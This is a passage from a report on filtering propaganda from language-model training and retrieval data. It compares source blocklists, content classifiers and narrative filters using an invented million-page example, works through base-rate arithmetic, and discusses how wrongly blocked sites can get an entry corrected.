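Coverage is much harder to estimate than over-blocking. Suppose a blocklist removes 400 unwanted pages and leaves 600 among the 998,000 pages it keeps. A random sample of 1,000 kept pages has a 55% chance of containing none of the 600. Searching the kept pages for names and phrases from known false stories and sampling the matches more heavily helps. If 10,000 pages match and 50 of a random sample of 1,000 matches are unwanted, the matches contain about 500 unwanted pages.

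But even if another sample of 1,000, drawn from the 988,000 pages that didn't match, contained no unwanted pages, that group could still hold about 3,000 more. Estimated coverage could then be anywhere from 10% to 44%, even without counting the uncertainty in the first sample. Planted copies give a clearer answer because the developer knows how many there are. They show how well a filter catches each kind of copy, but not how common that kind is on the web.

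For retrieval, the developer should plant the copies in a private search index, since publishing them would spread the false stories. For training data, the developer must remove the copies before training.

### A million pages through three filters

An invented corpus shows how the measures fit together. It has a million pages, of which 1,000 spread false stories from propaganda sites and 999,000 are wanted. The filters have these invented error rates:

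- The source blocklist removes everything on the sites it lists, which by mistake include a blogging host with 1,000 pages.
- The content filter is a trained classifier. It catches 90% of original articles and copies and 40% of retellings and translations. It also removes 25% of corrections and 0.5% of other wanted pages.
- The narrative filter has a catalogue that covers 80% of the false stories. For those stories, it catches 90% of the pages that assert them and removes 25% of the corrections. It also removes 100 unrelated pages.

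| Pages | Number | Source blocklist removes | Content filter removes | Narrative filter removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, on listed sites | 400 | 400 | 360 | 288 |
| Unwanted, on renamed sites not yet listed | 100 | 0 | 90 | 72 |
| Unwanted copies on other sites | 250 | 0 | 225 | 180 |
| Unwanted retellings and translations on other sites | 250 | 0 | 100 | 180 |
| Wanted, on propaganda sites | 600 | 600 | 3 | 0 |
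| Wanted, on the blogging host | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Corrections on other sites | 400 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| All other wanted pages | 997,000 | 0 | 4,985 | 100 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **2,000** | **5,868** | **900** |

These counts give the following results:

| | Source blocklist | Content filter | Narrative filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted pages removed | 400 | 775 | 720 |
| Wanted pages removed | 1,600 | 5,093 | 180 |
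| Coverage | 40% | 77.5% | 72% |
| Over-blocking, share of wanted pages | 0.16% | 0.51% | 0.02% |
| Over-blocking, share of removals | 80% | 87% | 20% |

Deleting the entry for the blogging host from the blocklist reduces over-blocking to 0.06% of wanted pages and 60% of removals, without reducing coverage. Running the corrected blocklist together with the narrative filter would raise coverage to 83%. The combination would remove 832 unwanted pages and 780 wanted ones, so slightly under half of the removals would be mistakes.

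The narrative filter does best here mainly because its assumed rate of removing unrelated pages is low. If it removed 0.5% of them, as the content filter does, 88% of its removals would be mistakes. Nobody has measured the actual rate on a training dataset. *CuraWeb* suggests that mistaken removals could be a problem, because 37.5% of the text pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.99 were not true duplicates. The researchers were looking for repeated documents, not shared stories, but a narrative filter compares texts in the same way. They also found that the same score meant different things in different language models, so a developer who changes the model has to choose the threshold again.

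#### Why rare pages make mistakes common

Most of the content filter's mistakes come from the 997,000 ordinary pages, even though it gets 99.5% of them right. If a share *b* of all pages is unwanted, and a filter removes a share *c* of the unwanted pages and *f* of the wanted ones, the share of its removals that are mistakes is:

*f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*)

With *c* = 90% and *f* = 0.5%, the result depends heavily on how common unwanted pages are.

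| Unwanted share of all pages | Mistakes as a share of removals |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 85% |
| 0.01% | 98% |

Tests on collections with many unwanted documents, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used for their keyword list, can make a filter look far more precise than it will be on the web. If 0.1% of web pages are unwanted and a filter catches 90% of them, the share of acceptable pages it removes (*f*) must stay below about 0.09% for most of its removals to be correct.

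A second check can reduce mistakes with modest extra computation, because it runs only on the pages that the first filter flagged. In the example, those 5,868 pages are 0.6% of the corpus. If a larger model correctly classified 95% of the wanted pages and 95% of the unwanted ones, the two filters together would remove about 736 unwanted pages and 255 wanted ones. Mistakes would fall from 87% of removals to 26%, but coverage would also fall, from 77.5% to 74%. The improvement would be smaller if both models tended to misclassify the same pages.

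### Getting a mistake corrected

A wrong blocklist entry is easy to correct once somebody accepts responsibility for it, but at first nobody did for the Dutch list. TorrentFreak asked Ziggo, a large provider that used the list, why it blocked Weibo and ShareChat. Ziggo referred the question to NLconnect. NLconnect pointed to the Lithuanian regulator, which didn't reply. The Dutch regulator ACM said the list's content was a matter for the public prosecutor and the justice ministry.

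NLconnect later dropped the Lithuanian entries, and in August 2026 ACM published its own list. It contains over 200 sites, according to Telecompaper's *Dutch watchdog compiles new list of Russian media sites banned in EU*. Both lists combine existing ones, but ACM's *Praktische lijst met websites van gesanctioneerde (media)entiteiten* (2026) includes a log for recording the changes in each version. ACM says internet providers remain responsible for the blocking, so an affected site may still have to approach both ACM and the providers.

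Freedom Internet also makes its blocking visible to users. *Russische websites geblokkeerd door Freedom* (2026) explains that the provider publishes its blocklist and redirects people who try to visit a listed site, which triggers a warning in their browser. Website owners get no such notice when a developer drops their pages from training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually don't release their filtering code or its results.

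Content filters are harder to challenge even when the developer publishes them. A classifier has no entry for a site owner to dispute, and changing its threshold affects every other page. The developer can add an exception for the site, but only after somebody notices the problem. A narrative filter has an entry for each claim, and a publisher can dispute an entry with evidence if the catalogue is public.

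The table below compares the three methods as applied to propaganda, except where it names another subject. "Measured" means someone has measured the result in at least one real case, which may not represent others. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the method works or from related evidence.

| | Source blocklist | Content filter | Narrative filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage after renaming | None until someone lists the new address (inferred) | Little change if the text stays the same (inferred) | Little change if the claim is in the catalogue (inferred) |
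| Coverage of copies on other sites | Low: known government and news domains held 12% of matching Chinese documents (measured) | High for exact copies of known texts, falling quickly with edits (inferred) | High for catalogued claims (inferred) |
| Coverage of paraphrases | None on unlisted sites (inferred) | Low for text matching (inferred); unknown for classifiers on web data | Good at grouping English news (measured); unknown for most other languages |
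| Over-blocking | A few large sites can cause much of it, on adult lists (measured); unknown for propaganda lists | 10% of removals for one set of quality rules (measured); unknown for propaganda | From 10% to 98% of corrections, depending on the model, on social media (measured); unknown for training data |
| Cost | Negligible computing, plus staff time to maintain the list (inferred) | 0.83% of training computing for one biology filter (measured) | 27 chip-days for 428 million passages (measured); about 9,000 for a large web dataset (inferred) |
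| Delay | 29 to 233 days before investigators published new Pravda sites (measured) | None for familiar kinds of text (inferred); unknown for new kinds of propaganda | Median of 49 to 83 days before fact-checkers refuted a story (measured) |
| Ease of appeal | Easy if the list is public and has a responsible owner (inferred) | Hard, because there is no single entry to correct (inferred) | Moderate if the catalogue is public (inferred) |
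| Success rate of appeals | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
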